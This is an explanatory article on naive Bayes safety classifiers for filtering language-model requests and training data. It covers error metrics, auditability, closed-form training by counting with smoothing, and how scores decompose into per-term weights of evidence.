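# Naive Bayes safety classifiers trained by counting: how they can be audited and what they cost in accuracy

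## Background on safety classifiers, screening and audits

A safety classifier is a program that sorts items into harmful and harmless, so that its operator can block, remove or review the harmful ones. It computes a score for each item and flags the item if the score is above a threshold that the operator chooses. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run these classifiers on the requests that users send. Some also run them before training, on the text a model will learn from.

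The leading classifiers for these jobs are neural networks with hundreds of millions or billions of parameters (numbers set during training). Reading these numbers reveals little about why one text scores higher than another. A naive Bayes classifier, familiar from email spam filters, is far simpler. It learns by counting how often each term (a word, or a short sequence of words or characters) appears in harmful and in harmless examples, and people can read the result as a list. That makes it attractive where outsiders have to check a filter, if it is accurate enough to be worth checking.

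### Filters on requests and on training data

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a biology classifier that filters requests to Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. When the classifier fires, a less capable model, Claude Opus 5, answers instead. Anthropic first wrote a "constitution", a set of rules that separates protected content from permitted content. It then developed training examples from those rules and trained the classifier on them. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results. A user can therefore set off a block with words that someone else wrote.

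The second kind of filter works on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the words of a large body of text. Removing dangerous passages from that text leaves less dangerous information for the model to learn. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered about 410 million web documents for biology that could help someone make biological weapons, using a set of research papers as a proxy for dangerous material. The first stage is a list of 6,178 terms. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data, and about 92% of the web documents passed. The team tried both discarding all the rest and sending them to a second stage, a neural network trained on 198,184 labeled documents. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, scored each document for information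 related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and removed those above a threshold.

Mistakes are easier to notice when a classifier filters requests than when it screens training data. A user whose request the filter blocks can complain, and Anthropic asks users to do so. If a developer wrongly drops a textbook chapter from the training data, nobody complains, and the loss may show only as a gap in the model's knowledge that someone would have to look for.

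### Errors and how to count them

A classifier can flag a harmless item, which is a false positive, or let a harmful one through, which is a false negative, or miss. In a request filter, a false positive denies a user an answer, and a miss may give somebody else a dangerous one. *DETER* (2026), a study of how to suppress knowledge during pretraining, points out that when a classifier filters training data instead, misses leave unwanted documents for the model to learn from, and false positives remove text that might have been useful.

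Suppose that a filter screens 1,000 items, of which 20 are harmful.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of screened items that are truly harmful, here 2%. The usual measures follow from the table:

- Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter flags: 18 of 20, or 90%.
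- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter flags: 49 of 980, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful: 18 of 67, or about 27%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which comes to about 0.41.

Accuracy, the share of all items that the filter sorts correctly, is 94.9% here, but a filter that never flagged anything would reach 98%. Researchers therefore tend to report F1. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), for example, used a form of F1 in *GLiGuard* to compare their safety classifier with six others. F1 gives precision and recall equal importance, which is a weakness when an operator cares much more about one than the other.

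Precision also depends heavily on the share of screened items that are harmful. If only one of the 1,000 items were harmful, a filter with the same recall and false positive rate would be right in fewer than 2 of every 100 flags. The choice of test items therefore affects precision too. O'Brien and colleagues measured their term list on two test sets, and recall was 98% on both. Precision was 58% on the first and 44% on the second, to which the team had added web documents that the list had already flagged, most of them harmless.

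A lower threshold catches more harmful items but also flags more harmless ones. Zaratiana and colleagues set theirs at 0.5 for categories of harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold of their neural network at 0.0105, because they preferred to remove too much rather than too little. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) placed a strict filter in front of a small language model. The share of 720 harmful test prompts that received an answer fell from 73% to 2%, while refusals among 250 harmless prompts rose from 1% to 11%. The harmless prompts came from a test set designed to provoke needless refusals, so ordinary users would probably see fewer of these refusals.

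### What makes screening high-stakes

Harmful content is rare in the traffic that request filters screen. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a filter for weapons-related content flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's live traffic, or one exchange in 2,000. That figure includes false positives and leaves out misses, so it is not the base rate, but the base rate cannot have been much higher unless the filter missed most of the weapons-related content. At a base rate of 0.05%, a filter with a false positive rate of 0.1% produces more wrong flags than right ones.

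A single harmful request that gets past a classifier can do grave damage. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, its classifier blocked almost all biology queries. The company knew many were legitimate, but judged that misuse in this field could be catastrophic. Harmless and harmful work are also hard to tell apart in biology. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash, and a request for help with such work could look alarming. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a similar policy for cybersecurity as a "safety margin", in which the classifier deliberately blocks requests that are probably benign and lets through only those that look clearly safe.

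Because of that caution, the classifiers also divert requests from people who have done nothing wrong. In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier, and in its tests the number of diverted biology requests fell by about 85%. By the company's later standard, most of the diversions at launch had been unnecessary.

A diverted request still gets an answer from another model, but a wrong flag elsewhere can do more damage. CTV News' *Meta accounts being disabled for unclear reasons* describes a 21-year-old woman in Texas whose account Meta banned under its policy on child sexual exploitation. Meta did not tell her which post had broken the rules, and restored the account only after the BBC contacted its press office. In *A Google account ban just went viral*, Sharma (2026) reported that Google admitted in November 2026 that it had suspended a developer's account by mistake. The suspension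 came from a system against account hijacking, not a text filter. Neither case is evidence of how often text filters err, but both show why people flagged by automated systems want an explanation.

### Four questions an audit can ask

In an audit, someone other than a system's builder checks the builder's claims about it. The auditor of a safety classifier has four things to find out, and each requires different evidence.

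To check that a model was built from the stated data, an auditor needs the data and a training procedure that gives the same result when somebody else runs it. At present, outsiders mostly have to take the developers' word. OpenAI wrote in the documentation of an open model that it had filtered the training data for hazardous biosecurity knowledge, but Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025) that the large companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work. Checking also matters for political reasons, because the methods that remove dangerous content can also remove historical events or unwelcome viewpoints, as *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns. Anyone who filters public data can also influence the models that other developers train on it,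 without those developers' knowledge.

To learn what a model relies on, an auditor needs to see inside it or at least probe it systematically, because a model can have a low overall error rate and still rely on the wrong features. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI systems, cautions that safety classifiers often flag content about marginalized groups too readily. When a classifier uses a list of terms, an expert can simply read the list and object to particular entries. O'Brien and colleagues published a random sample of 100 terms from their list, which includes "bioinformatics", the name of an entire field, and "taq dna polymerase", a routine laboratory enzyme. They kept a term if at least 40% of its occurrences were in dangerous papers, so up to 60% could come from ordinary biology.

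A person affected by a flag usually wants to know why the model flagged that particular item, which a general description of the model can't explain. In Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook's AI* (2026), Michael McConnell of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, calls the disabling of accounts "not only inexplicable: unexplained". Anthropic tells users when it has switched models and publishes the broad categories that can cause a switch. It had at first kept some of Fable 5's safeguards invisible. In a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced, the company called this "the wrong tradeoff", but explained that it had done so because people can probe a safeguard they can see. This concern is greater for a filter that names the exact words behind each flag, since the same explanation would help someone trying to evade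 it.

An auditor can estimate a classifier's error rate without seeing inside the model, by running it on items whose correct labels are known. The difficulty lies in the items and the labels. Chen and colleagues had no labeled documents for their purpose, so they generated them with a language model. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that the company's classifier for nuclear topics flagged harmless conversations about current events, and concludes that real conversations often fall into gray areas that synthetic data captures poorly. The labels also depend on policy. For Fable 5.1, a later model, Anthropic defines false positives as uses that "the classifier is not intended to block", so a harmless request that the company means to block does not count as an error. An auditor who labels by actual harm would find a higher false positive rate.

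Anthropic says that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, tested Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". The company gave no error rates, and testing a classifier's behavior does not show what data it was trained on.

### Counting or a neural network

All the parameters of a count-based model come from counts of the training data. In naive Bayes, each term has a weight that compares how common the term is in harmful and harmless examples. A text's score is the sum of its terms' weights plus a constant for the prior odds, which are the odds that the text is harmful before considering its words. Two people who use the same labeled examples and counting rules will get the same weights.

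Zaratiana and colleagues built a neural classifier that is small for this field, with 0.3 billion parameters, compared with 7 to 27 billion in the models they tested it against. Unlike Naive Bayes, it processes a text as a whole, so the contribution of each word depends on all the others. Its parameters come from iterative training, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the correct labels, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the gap, and repeats this many times. No parameter belongs to a particular word. The outcome also depends on settings such as the size of each adjustment and the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training.

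A classifier that looks only at words is not necessarily trained by counting. FastText, which Chen and colleagues included in their comparison, treats a text as an unordered collection of word pairs. It uses orders of magnitude less compute than even their small language model but, like that model, gets its parameters by iterative training.

The proposal is to use naive Bayes for safety filters that outsiders must be able to audit, either alone or as the first step of a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute passes only some items on to one that needs more. An auditor who has the training examples could repeat the count and compare the resulting weights with those in use. The auditor could also read the weights to see which terms the filter relies on, and add up the weights in a flagged text to see why it was flagged, without a second model to interpret the first. Measuring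 the error rate would require the same labeled test items as for any other classifier. The proposal appeals most to people who think decisions with serious consequences require models that humans can read.

The main objection is that a Naive Bayes filter may be wrong too often. It treats terms as if they occurred independently of one another within each class, and it ignores word order beyond short sequences. Yet whether a text is harmful often depends on how its words combine and on who is asking for what. A news discussion of a nuclear program shares much of its vocabulary with a request for weapons advice, and a question about venom may come from a drug developer or a poisoner. Even classifiers that use context struggle with such cases, and a count-based model has less information to use. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes filtering as hard to get right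 for dual-use information, which has both beneficial and harmful applications. When harm is rare, even a modest rise in the false positive rate means many more wrong flags. A user whose harmless request is blocked still goes without an answer, even if the filter's arithmetic can be clearly explained.

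## How naive Bayes is trained by counting

The parameters of a naive Bayes classifier are the probability of each class and the probability of each term within each class. Training computes each probability from labeled examples as a ratio of two counts, and these ratios are the exact solution to an optimization problem. *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) traces the method to M. E. Maron of the RAND Corporation, who used it in 1961 to sort journal abstracts by subject.

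A small invented corpus illustrates the calculation. It holds 100 threatening messages with 1,000 words in total, and 900 harmless messages with 9,000 words. The vocabulary, which is the list of terms that the model counts, has 1,000 entries. Three of them occur this often:

| Term | Threatening messages | Harmless messages |
|---|---|---|
| detonate | 19 | 0 |
| school | 39 | 99 |
| homework | 3 | 399 |

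### The likelihood of the labeled texts

The likelihood is the probability that a model with given parameters assigns to the whole training set. Maximum-likelihood training chooses the parameters that maximize this probability.

The usual version for text, the multinomial model, treats every text as the product of a simple random process. The process picks a class c with probability p(c). It then fills each word position by drawing a term from that class's list of probabilities, regardless of what stands in the other positions. A text with the terms t₁ to tₘ therefore has the probability

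p(text, c) = p(c) × p(t₁ | c) × p(t₂ | c) × … × p(tₘ | c)

The full formula in McCallum and Nigam (1998), *A Comparison of Event Models for Naive Bayes Text Classification*, also has factors for the length of the text and the number of ways to order its words. These factors do not contain the parameters, so they do not affect the maximization, provided that length does not depend on the class. Threats may well be shorter than other messages, which would violate this assumption, but Eyheramendy, Lewis and Madigan (2003), in *On the Naive Bayes Model for Text Categorization*, found that relaxing it generally did not change the classifier's performance.

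The likelihood of the training set is the product of these probabilities over all the texts. Its logarithm is easier to handle, because it turns products into sums and has its maximum in the same place. Let N(c) be the number of texts in class c, and n(t, c) the number of times that term t occurs in them. Collecting equal terms gives

log L = Σ N(c) log p(c) + Σ Σ n(t, c) log p(t | c)

where the single sum runs over the classes and the double sum over classes and terms. For the toy corpus this comes to three separate lines:

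- 100 log p(threatening) + 900 log p(harmless)
- 19 log p(detonate | threatening) + 39 log p(school | threatening) + 3 log p(homework | threatening) + …
- 0 log p(detonate | harmless) + 99 log p(school | harmless) + 399 log p(homework | harmless) + …

Each parameter appears in only one line, and the probabilities within each line must add up to 1, so each line can be maximized separately.

The problem can be split this way because of the independence assumption. If the probability of a term depended on the other terms in the text, the model would need parameters for combinations of terms. In *Bags of Words*, Chiang (2019) asks students what would go wrong if they counted how often each whole document appeared in each class. Almost every new document would have a count of zero. A vocabulary of 1,000 terms allows 10³⁰ different ten-word messages, but with the independence assumption, the toy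 model needs only 2,000 term probabilities and two class probabilities.

### Maximizing with a Lagrange multiplier

Each line is a sum of counts, each multiplied by the logarithm of a probability. For one class, n(t) is the count of term t, p(t) is its probability and n is the total number of words. The task is to maximize Σ n(t) log p(t) subject to Σ p(t) = 1. Without the constraint, the sum would have no maximum, because raising any probability raises it.

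A Lagrange multiplier, written λ, builds the constraint into the function. The proof by Collins, in *The Naive Bayes Model, Maximum-Likelihood Estimation, and the EM Algorithm*, goes through these steps:

1. Form the function G = Σ n(t) log p(t) − λ (Σ p(t) − 1).
2. Differentiate it with respect to one probability, which gives n(t) ÷ p(t) − λ.
3. Set the derivative to zero and rearrange, so that p(t) = n(t) ÷ λ.
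4. Add up this equation over all terms. The left side comes to 1, so λ must equal Σ n(t), which is n.
5. Substitute n for λ, which gives p(t) = n(t) ÷ n.

The logarithm curves downward everywhere, so this point is the only maximum. At that point n(t) ÷ p(t) is the same for every term, so shifting a little probability from one term to another does not increase the likelihood.

Applying the same argument to the classes gives p(c) = N(c) ÷ N, where N is the number of texts. In the toy corpus, the probability of a threatening message is 100 ÷ 1,000, or 0.1. The probability of "detonate" within threatening messages is 19 ÷ 1,000, or 0.019. Chiang calls the procedure "count and divide".

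### Counting words or counting texts

Collins derives the result for the Bernoulli version of naive Bayes, which records only whether each term is present in a text. Its parameter for a term, p(t | c), is the share of class c's texts that contain the term. To get the probability of a text, the model multiplies p(t | c) for every vocabulary term that is present and 1 − p(t | c) for every term that is absent. The same proof applies because presence and absence are two outcomes whose probabilities add up to 1.

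McCallum and Nigam explain the difference with articles from their Reuters collection, each of which carries a date and so contains at least one number. The presence of a number therefore doesn't help the Bernoulli model classify an article. But articles about company earnings contain many numbers, and the multinomial model can use that count.

The multinomial and Bernoulli versions can classify the same text differently. In *Text classification and Naive Bayes*, Manning, Raghavan and Schütze (2009) train both on four short documents, three about China and one not, then classify a document that contains "Chinese" three times and "Tokyo" and "Japan" once each. The multinomial model assigns it to the China class because the three occurrences of "Chinese" outweigh the other two words. The Bernoulli model counts "Chinese" only once and assigns the document to the other class.

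McCallum and Nigam compared the models on five collections, varying the size of the vocabulary. The best accuracy on four of them was:

| Collection | Classes | Multinomial | Bernoulli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo science pages | 95 | 54% | 41% |
| Company web pages | 71 | 74% | 46% |
| Newsgroup articles | 20 | 85% | 74% |
| University web pages | 4 | 86% | 87% |

On the fifth dataset, the Reuters articles, McCallum and Nigam used a measure that combines precision and recall, and the multinomial model scored 4.8 percentage points higher on average. Across all five datasets, it made 27% fewer errors on average. The Bernoulli model did best with small vocabularies and got worse as the vocabulary grew. McCallum and Nigam had no explanation for the Bernoulli model's narrow win on the university pages.

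These tests sorted texts by topic, with up to 95 classes, so the size of the advantage may differ when separating harmful from harmless requests. A better reason to prefer the multinomial model for safety filters is that they process texts of very different lengths, from one-line questions to whole files. A long text is more likely to contain any given word, whatever its class. Manning and colleagues warn that a Bernoulli model might assign an entire book to the class China because it contains the word "China" once.

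The Bernoulli model has two practical advantages. It can handle facts that are not words, such as whether an email has several recipients, the same way it handles words. In a multinomial model, such a fact would compete with the words for a share of the same total probability. The Bernoulli model also limits the influence of any single example, because it counts each message at most once per word. The 19 occurrences of "detonate" could come from 19 messages or from one message that repeats the word, and the multinomial count would be the same.

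### Zero counts and smoothing

"Detonate" never occurs in the harmless messages, so its maximum-likelihood probability there is 0 ÷ 9,000, or zero. One zero makes the whole product zero. A message about a chemistry assignment that contained "homework" five times and "detonate" once would get a zero probability of being harmless from the model. If the message also contained a word that had never occurred in a threat, both products would be zero and would not show which class was more likely.

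This is a fault in the criterion, so a more careful calculation would not remove it. Giving any probability to a word that did not occur means taking it from words that did, which lowers the likelihood of the training set. But 9,000 words are far too few to establish that harmless people never write "detonate". Manning and colleagues point out that no training set is large enough to represent rare events adequately.

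The standard remedy is to add a small constant to every count, and it has a justification in probability theory. A prior distribution describes which parameter values are plausible before anyone looks at the data. For a list of probabilities that add up to 1, the usual choice is the Dirichlet distribution, whose density is proportional to

Π p(t | c)^(a − 1)

with the product running over all terms. If a is 1, every possible list of probabilities is equally plausible. If a is greater than 1, the prior favors lists in which the terms have similar probabilities.

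Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood. The part of the likelihood that concerns class c is Π p(t | c)^n(t, c), so the exponents add up and the result is proportional to

Π p(t | c)^(n(t, c) + a − 1)

This is another Dirichlet distribution. To find its highest point, repeat the Lagrange calculation with n(t, c) + a − 1 in place of n(t, c). With a = 2, the effect is to add 1 to every count. One can also take the average of the distribution instead of its highest point. The average of a Dirichlet distribution is proportional to the exponents plus 1, that is, to n(t, c) + a, so a = 1 is then enough to add 1 to every count. Both routes lead to the same formula:

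p(t | c) = (n(t, c) + α) ÷ (n(c) + αV)

Here α is the smoothing constant, n(c) is the number of words in class c and V is the size of the vocabulary. Including αV makes the probabilities add up to 1, because the formula adds α once for every term in the vocabulary. For the same reason, both classes must use the same vocabulary, including terms that occur in only one of them.

With α = 1, the denominators for the toy corpus are 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000 for threatening messages and 9,000 + 1,000 = 10,000 for harmless ones.

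| Term | Probability in threatening messages | Probability in harmless messages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| detonate | 20 ÷ 2,000 = 0.01 | 1 ÷ 10,000 = 0.0001 | 100 |
| school | 40 ÷ 2,000 = 0.02 | 100 ÷ 10,000 = 0.01 | 2 |
| homework | 4 ÷ 2,000 = 0.002 | 400 ÷ 10,000 = 0.04 | 0.05 |

A term is evidence of a threat if its ratio is above 1 and evidence against a threat if its ratio is below 1. A term's weight is the logarithm of its ratio.

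The smoothed values are no longer maximum-likelihood estimates. Smoothing lowers the probability of "detonate" in threatening messages from 0.019 to 0.01, and the training set is less probable under the smoothed values. Training is still closed-form because the values come directly from a formula. The prior has less influence as the data grow. In the toy corpus, smoothing adds 1,000 imaginary words to the 1,000 real ones in the threatening class, so the prior has as much influence there as the data.

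### The algorithm and its cost

The whole of training fits in four steps:

1. Set all counts to zero.
2. Go through the labeled texts once. For each text, add 1 to the number of texts in its class. For each word in it that belongs to the vocabulary, add 1 to the count of that term in that class.
3. Divide the number of texts in each class by the number of all texts.
4. For each term and each class, apply the smoothing formula.

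If nobody has fixed the vocabulary beforehand, the program can collect it during the same pass.

Training time is proportional to the number of words in the training set plus the product of the number of classes and the vocabulary size. For the toy corpus, that means 10,000 additions to a count and about 2,000 divisions. Manning and colleagues call this running time optimal because any method has to read the data at least once. In *LLMs or Naive Bayes?*, Sada, Mishin and colleagues (2026) report that a variant called complement naive Bayes trains in under a second on an ordinary processor. Their training sets held 10,000 to about 11,300 texts, and their model counted pairs of words as well as single ones.

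Memory use depends on the size of the vocabulary, not the amount of text, since the program can discard each text after counting its terms. Two classes and 100,000 terms require 200,000 counts, which take up less than a megabyte at four bytes each.

### What people still decide

The parameters depend on decisions people make before applying the formula. The labels matter most, because they are the model's only information about what counts as a threat. A single label can have a large effect on a rare term. If "detonate" had occurred just once among the 9,000 harmless words, its ratio would be 50 instead of 100. Whoever collects the examples also determines the class probabilities. The probability of a threat in the toy corpus is one in ten because the corpus contains 100 threats and 900 other messages, whatever the share in real traffic.

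Building the vocabulary means deciding, for example, whether to count word pairs, merge all numbers into one term or drop very common words, known as stop words. McCallum and Nigam found that using a stop-word list reduced accuracy on the university pages. Such lists can include useful words such as "my", which is an excellent sign of a student's home page. Jurafsky and Martin say that stop-word lists do not improve most text classifiers, and that keeping the full vocabulary is more common. A word that is not in the training set has no weight, so a new slang term for a weapon would not affect the score until someone added labeled examples containing it and counted again.

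The smoothing constant looks like a technicality, but it changes the ratios a good deal:

| Term | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 1 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| detonate | infinite | 1,580 | 100 | 5 |
| school | 3.5 | 3.3 | 2 | 0.78 |
| homework | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.05 | 0.055 |

Ten is far above the usual values, which lie between 0 and 1. At 10, the word "school" changes from evidence of a threat to evidence against one, even though the data are the same.

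When the threatening class has much less text than the harmless one, even α = 1 can make the model treat a word as a sign of a threat though it has appeared only in harmless messages. Suppose a word occurs once in the harmless messages and never in the threatening ones. Its smoothed probability is 1 ÷ 2,000 for threatening messages and 2 ÷ 10,000 for harmless ones, so its ratio is 2.5 and it counts as a sign of a threat. Such a word has to occur more than four times in harmless messages before it counts as harmless. Harmful examples are usually scarcer, so a safety filter with this setting could treat harmless users' unusual words as signs of harm. With α = 0.1 the ratio is about 0.75, so this word counts as harmless.

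According to Chiang, developers typically set the constant by trial and error. They use a formula to compute a model for each of several values, then keep the model that performs best on labeled texts outside the training set.

### Why logistic regression has no such formula

Logistic regression also gives each term a weight and adds the weights up. It converts the total into a probability with the function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), which rises from 0 to 1 as z increases:

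p(harmful | text) = σ(b + Σ w(t) n(t))

Here w(t) is the weight of term t, n(t) is the number of times t occurs in the text, and b is a constant. Training naive Bayes maximizes the joint probability of the texts and their labels, whereas training logistic regression maximizes the probability of the labels given the texts, without modeling how the texts arose.

For a single text, the derivative of the error measure with respect to one term's weight is the predicted probability minus the correct label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), multiplied by the number of times the term occurs (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Logistic Regression*). At the optimum, these products add up to zero over all the texts. For "school" in the toy corpus, this means that the predicted probability of a threat multiplied by the number of times "school" occurs, summed over all messages, must equal 39.

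So the condition involves the same count that naive Bayes uses, but each predicted probability depends on the weights of all the words in its message. If "school" and "homework" often occur together, changing the weight of one changes the best weight for the other. The conditions form a system of nonlinear equations, one for each term, and in general no formula solves it. In naive Bayes, the corresponding condition, n(t) ÷ p(t) = λ, contains the probability of only one term.

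Training therefore has to proceed in steps. Jurafsky and Martin work through one step for a favorable film review with three positive words and two negative ones. All weights start at zero, so the predicted probability that the review is favorable is 0.5, while the correct value is 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight of positive words rises to 0.15 and the weight of negative words to 0.10. The second change is in the wrong direction, and the program needs more examples to reverse it.

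Even so, the starting point does not determine where training ends. The error measure of logistic regression is convex, or bowl-shaped, so it has no local minima where training could get stuck. But it may have no lowest point, which is the zero-count problem in another form. "Detonate" occurs only in threatening messages, so every increase in its weight improves the fit a little, and the best weight would be infinite.

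The remedy is also similar. Developers regularize the model by adding a penalty for large weights to the error measure. If the penalty is on the squares of the weights, the penalized error curves upward in every direction, so it has exactly one minimum. Two teams with the same data, vocabulary and penalty will arrive at the same weights, apart from small differences due to when they stop training.

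Neural networks with several layers have no such guarantee. Their error measure is not convex, and Jurafsky and Martin note that training may get stuck in a local minimum and never find the best one. Training also starts from small random values instead of zeros, which is one reason the random seed affects the outcome.

Counting is guaranteed to find the parameters that maximize the likelihood only when every text is labeled. A developer with a few thousand labeled requests and millions of unlabeled ones might want to use them all. But the probability of an unlabeled text is a sum over the classes it might belong to, and Collins shows that with this sum inside the logarithm, the log-likelihood no longer splits into separate parts. The usual substitute is the expectation-maximization algorithm, which starts from random parameters, estimates how probable each label is for each text, counts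 again using those estimates, and repeats. It is guaranteed to reach a local optimum, which may not be the global one.

Chiang shows the consequences by running a simplified version of this algorithm on four two-word documents: "award notification", "enron canada", "enron america" and "award payment". In the first round, "award payment" fits both classes equally well. Depending on how the tie is broken, the algorithm either separates the two documents about awards from the two about Enron, or puts "award payment" with the Enron documents and leaves it there.

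## How the model scores a text, term by term

The model scores a text by adding a constant to the sum of the weights of the text's terms. This score is the logarithm of the odds that the text is harmful. A reviewer can list the constant and each weight on its own line, with the score as the total.

### From Bayes' rule to a sum

Training produces the probability of each word within harmful and within harmless texts. A filter needs the reverse, the probability that a text is harmful given its words. Bayes' rule supplies it:

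p(harmful | text) = p(harmful) × p(text | harmful) ÷ p(text)

The same rule holds for the harmless class. Dividing one equation by the other removes p(text) and leaves the odds that the text is harmful:

odds = prior odds × p(text | harmful) ÷ p(text | harmless)

The independence assumption makes the last fraction a product of ratios, one for each word, so the logarithm of the odds is a sum:

score = log(prior odds) + w(t₁) + w(t₂) + … + w(tₘ)

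Here w(t), the weight of term t, is log(p(t | harmful) ÷ p(t | harmless)). The function σ from logistic regression converts the score into a probability.

In the toy corpus, the prior odds are 1 to 9, with a natural logarithm of −2.20. The smoothed ratios of "detonate", "school" and "homework" were 100, 2 and 0.05, so their weights are 4.61, 0.69 and −3.00. Suppose a message contains each of these words once, and its other words all have a weight of zero. Its ledger, rounded after the calculation, looks like this:

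| Entry | Weight | Score so far | Probability of a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | −2.20 | −2.20 | 0.100 |
| detonate | 4.61 | 2.41 | 0.917 |
| school | 0.69 | 3.10 | 0.957 |
| homework | −3.00 | 0.11 | 0.526 |

Without "homework", the message would be a threat with a probability of 0.957. With it, the model is close to even odds.

### Weight of evidence in wartime codebreaking

British codebreakers scored guesses about German ciphers in the same way during the Second World War. Turing's *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, written during the war and typeset in 2015, explains the method with the example of a man who may have died of heart failure. The man died in bed, his father died of heart failure, and his bedroom was on the ground floor. Using made-up statistics, Turing divides the probability of each fact if the man died of heart failure by its probability if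 he did not, then converts the ratio to decibans by taking ten times its base-10 logarithm. The three facts score 4.3, 3.8 and 10 decibans. The prior odds of 1 to 4 subtract 6, which leaves 12.1 decibans, or odds of about 16 to 1 in favor of heart failure.

Turing's attack on the Vigenère cipher is even closer to a text classifier. The cipher shifts each letter by an amount that depends on a repeating key. Turing took the letter frequencies from a count of 1,000 letters of English, converted each into a score, and added up the scores of the letters that a candidate key would produce. One key scored −17 half-decibans on a column of nine letters, which divided its odds by about seven. Turing wrote that treating the letters as independent evidence is "not quite correct, but is a useful approximation".

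I. J. Good, Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, later published the idea as "weight of evidence". Its basic property, according to *Weight of Evidence* (Good, 1985), is that adding it to the initial log-odds gives the final log-odds. The naive Bayes score uses the same formula. In *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (Good, 1979), Good recalls that Turing called the unit based on natural logarithms a "natural ban". The toy ledger uses this unit. In decibans, its weights are 20 for "detonate", 3 for "school" and −13 for "homework".

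The codebreakers did these sums by hand on paper. According to Zabell (2023), in *The Secret Life of I. J. Good*, they used logarithms because adding was easier than multiplying, and they relied on the procedure against the German navy's Enigma machine for more than two years. Good believed that a deciban, or perhaps half of one, was about the smallest change in evidence that human intuition can perceive. The toy message with all three words is 0.46 decibans above even odds, so by that standard a person could hardly tell it from even odds.

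### What a reviewer learns from the ledger

*From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), which uses weight of evidence to explain classifiers, gives the example of a cough as a sign of flu. If people with flu are twice as likely to cough as healthy people, the weight of a cough is log 2. "School" has the same weight in the toy corpus because it makes up twice as large a share of the words in threatening messages as in other messages. This weight doubles the odds of a threat, which a reviewer could mistake for doubling the probability. On its own, it raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.18.

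The ledger also shows how the score would change without a particular word. If the message contained only "detonate" and "school", removing "school" would lower the probability from 0.957 to 0.917, and removing "detonate" would lower it to 0.18. With a threshold at even odds, the flag depends on "detonate" alone. This calculation is exact for the classifier in use.

The −2.20 in the first line reflects how common threats are in the training set, so the developers have to replace it when threats are rarer in real traffic. Good describes the same difficulty in court, where the initial probability that an accused person is guilty is much smaller if one thinks of them as a random person in the world than as a resident of the village where the crime took place.

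People seem to find such sums easy to follow. Domingos and Pazzani (1997), in *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss*, cite a 1990 report by Kononenko that doctors found the model's representation intuitive. This finding doesn't show whether the doctors caught the model's mistakes.

The ledger is harder to use for long texts. A reviewer with a thousand entries will probably look at the largest, but the small ones can decide the outcome. A word that is only 10% more frequent in harmful texts has a weight of 0.095, but a hundred such words add 9.5, twice as much as "detonate", and then no short list of words explains the flag.

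### Counting the same evidence twice

Weights of evidence always add up if each one takes account of the evidence before it. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) gives the exact rule for two pieces of evidence:

weight(e₁ and e₂) = weight(e₁) + weight(e₂, given e₁)

Naive Bayes replaces the last term with the weight of e₂ on its own. The two are equal if e₁ and e₂ are independent within each class, but words in real texts rarely are.

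Suppose that "fuse" occurs in the toy corpus exactly when "detonate" does. The two words then have the same counts and the same weight, 4.61. In a message that contains "detonate", "fuse" adds no information, so its weight should be zero, but the model adds another 4.61. For a message with "detonate", "fuse" and "school", this raises the score from 3.10 to 7.71 and the probability from 0.957 to 0.9996. The implied share of such messages that are harmless falls from about one in 23 to about one in 2,200.

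Double counting can also reverse a decision. If the same message contained "homework" twice, the model would give a threat probability of 85%, because it counts "detonate" and "fuse" as two pieces of evidence. Counting them as one would give 5%.

*Tackling the Poor Assumptions of Naive Bayes Text Classifiers* (Rennie, Shih and colleagues, 2003) illustrates the problem with a classifier that separates documents about Boston from documents about San Francisco. "San" and "Francisco" nearly always occur together, so each mention of San Francisco counts twice. The classifier therefore puts a document with five mentions of Boston and three of San Francisco in the San Francisco class.

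Rennie and colleagues also measured how far this can shift the scores on real news articles. Based on the share of barley articles in the training data, the constant in the score for that topic should have been −5.43. With one smoothing setting, the classifier made fewer errors when the constant was −94.6. That difference of 89 units corresponds to odds of more than 10³⁸ to 1, so the original scores could not have been meaningful as probabilities. Rennie and colleagues think the independence assumption is the likely cause.

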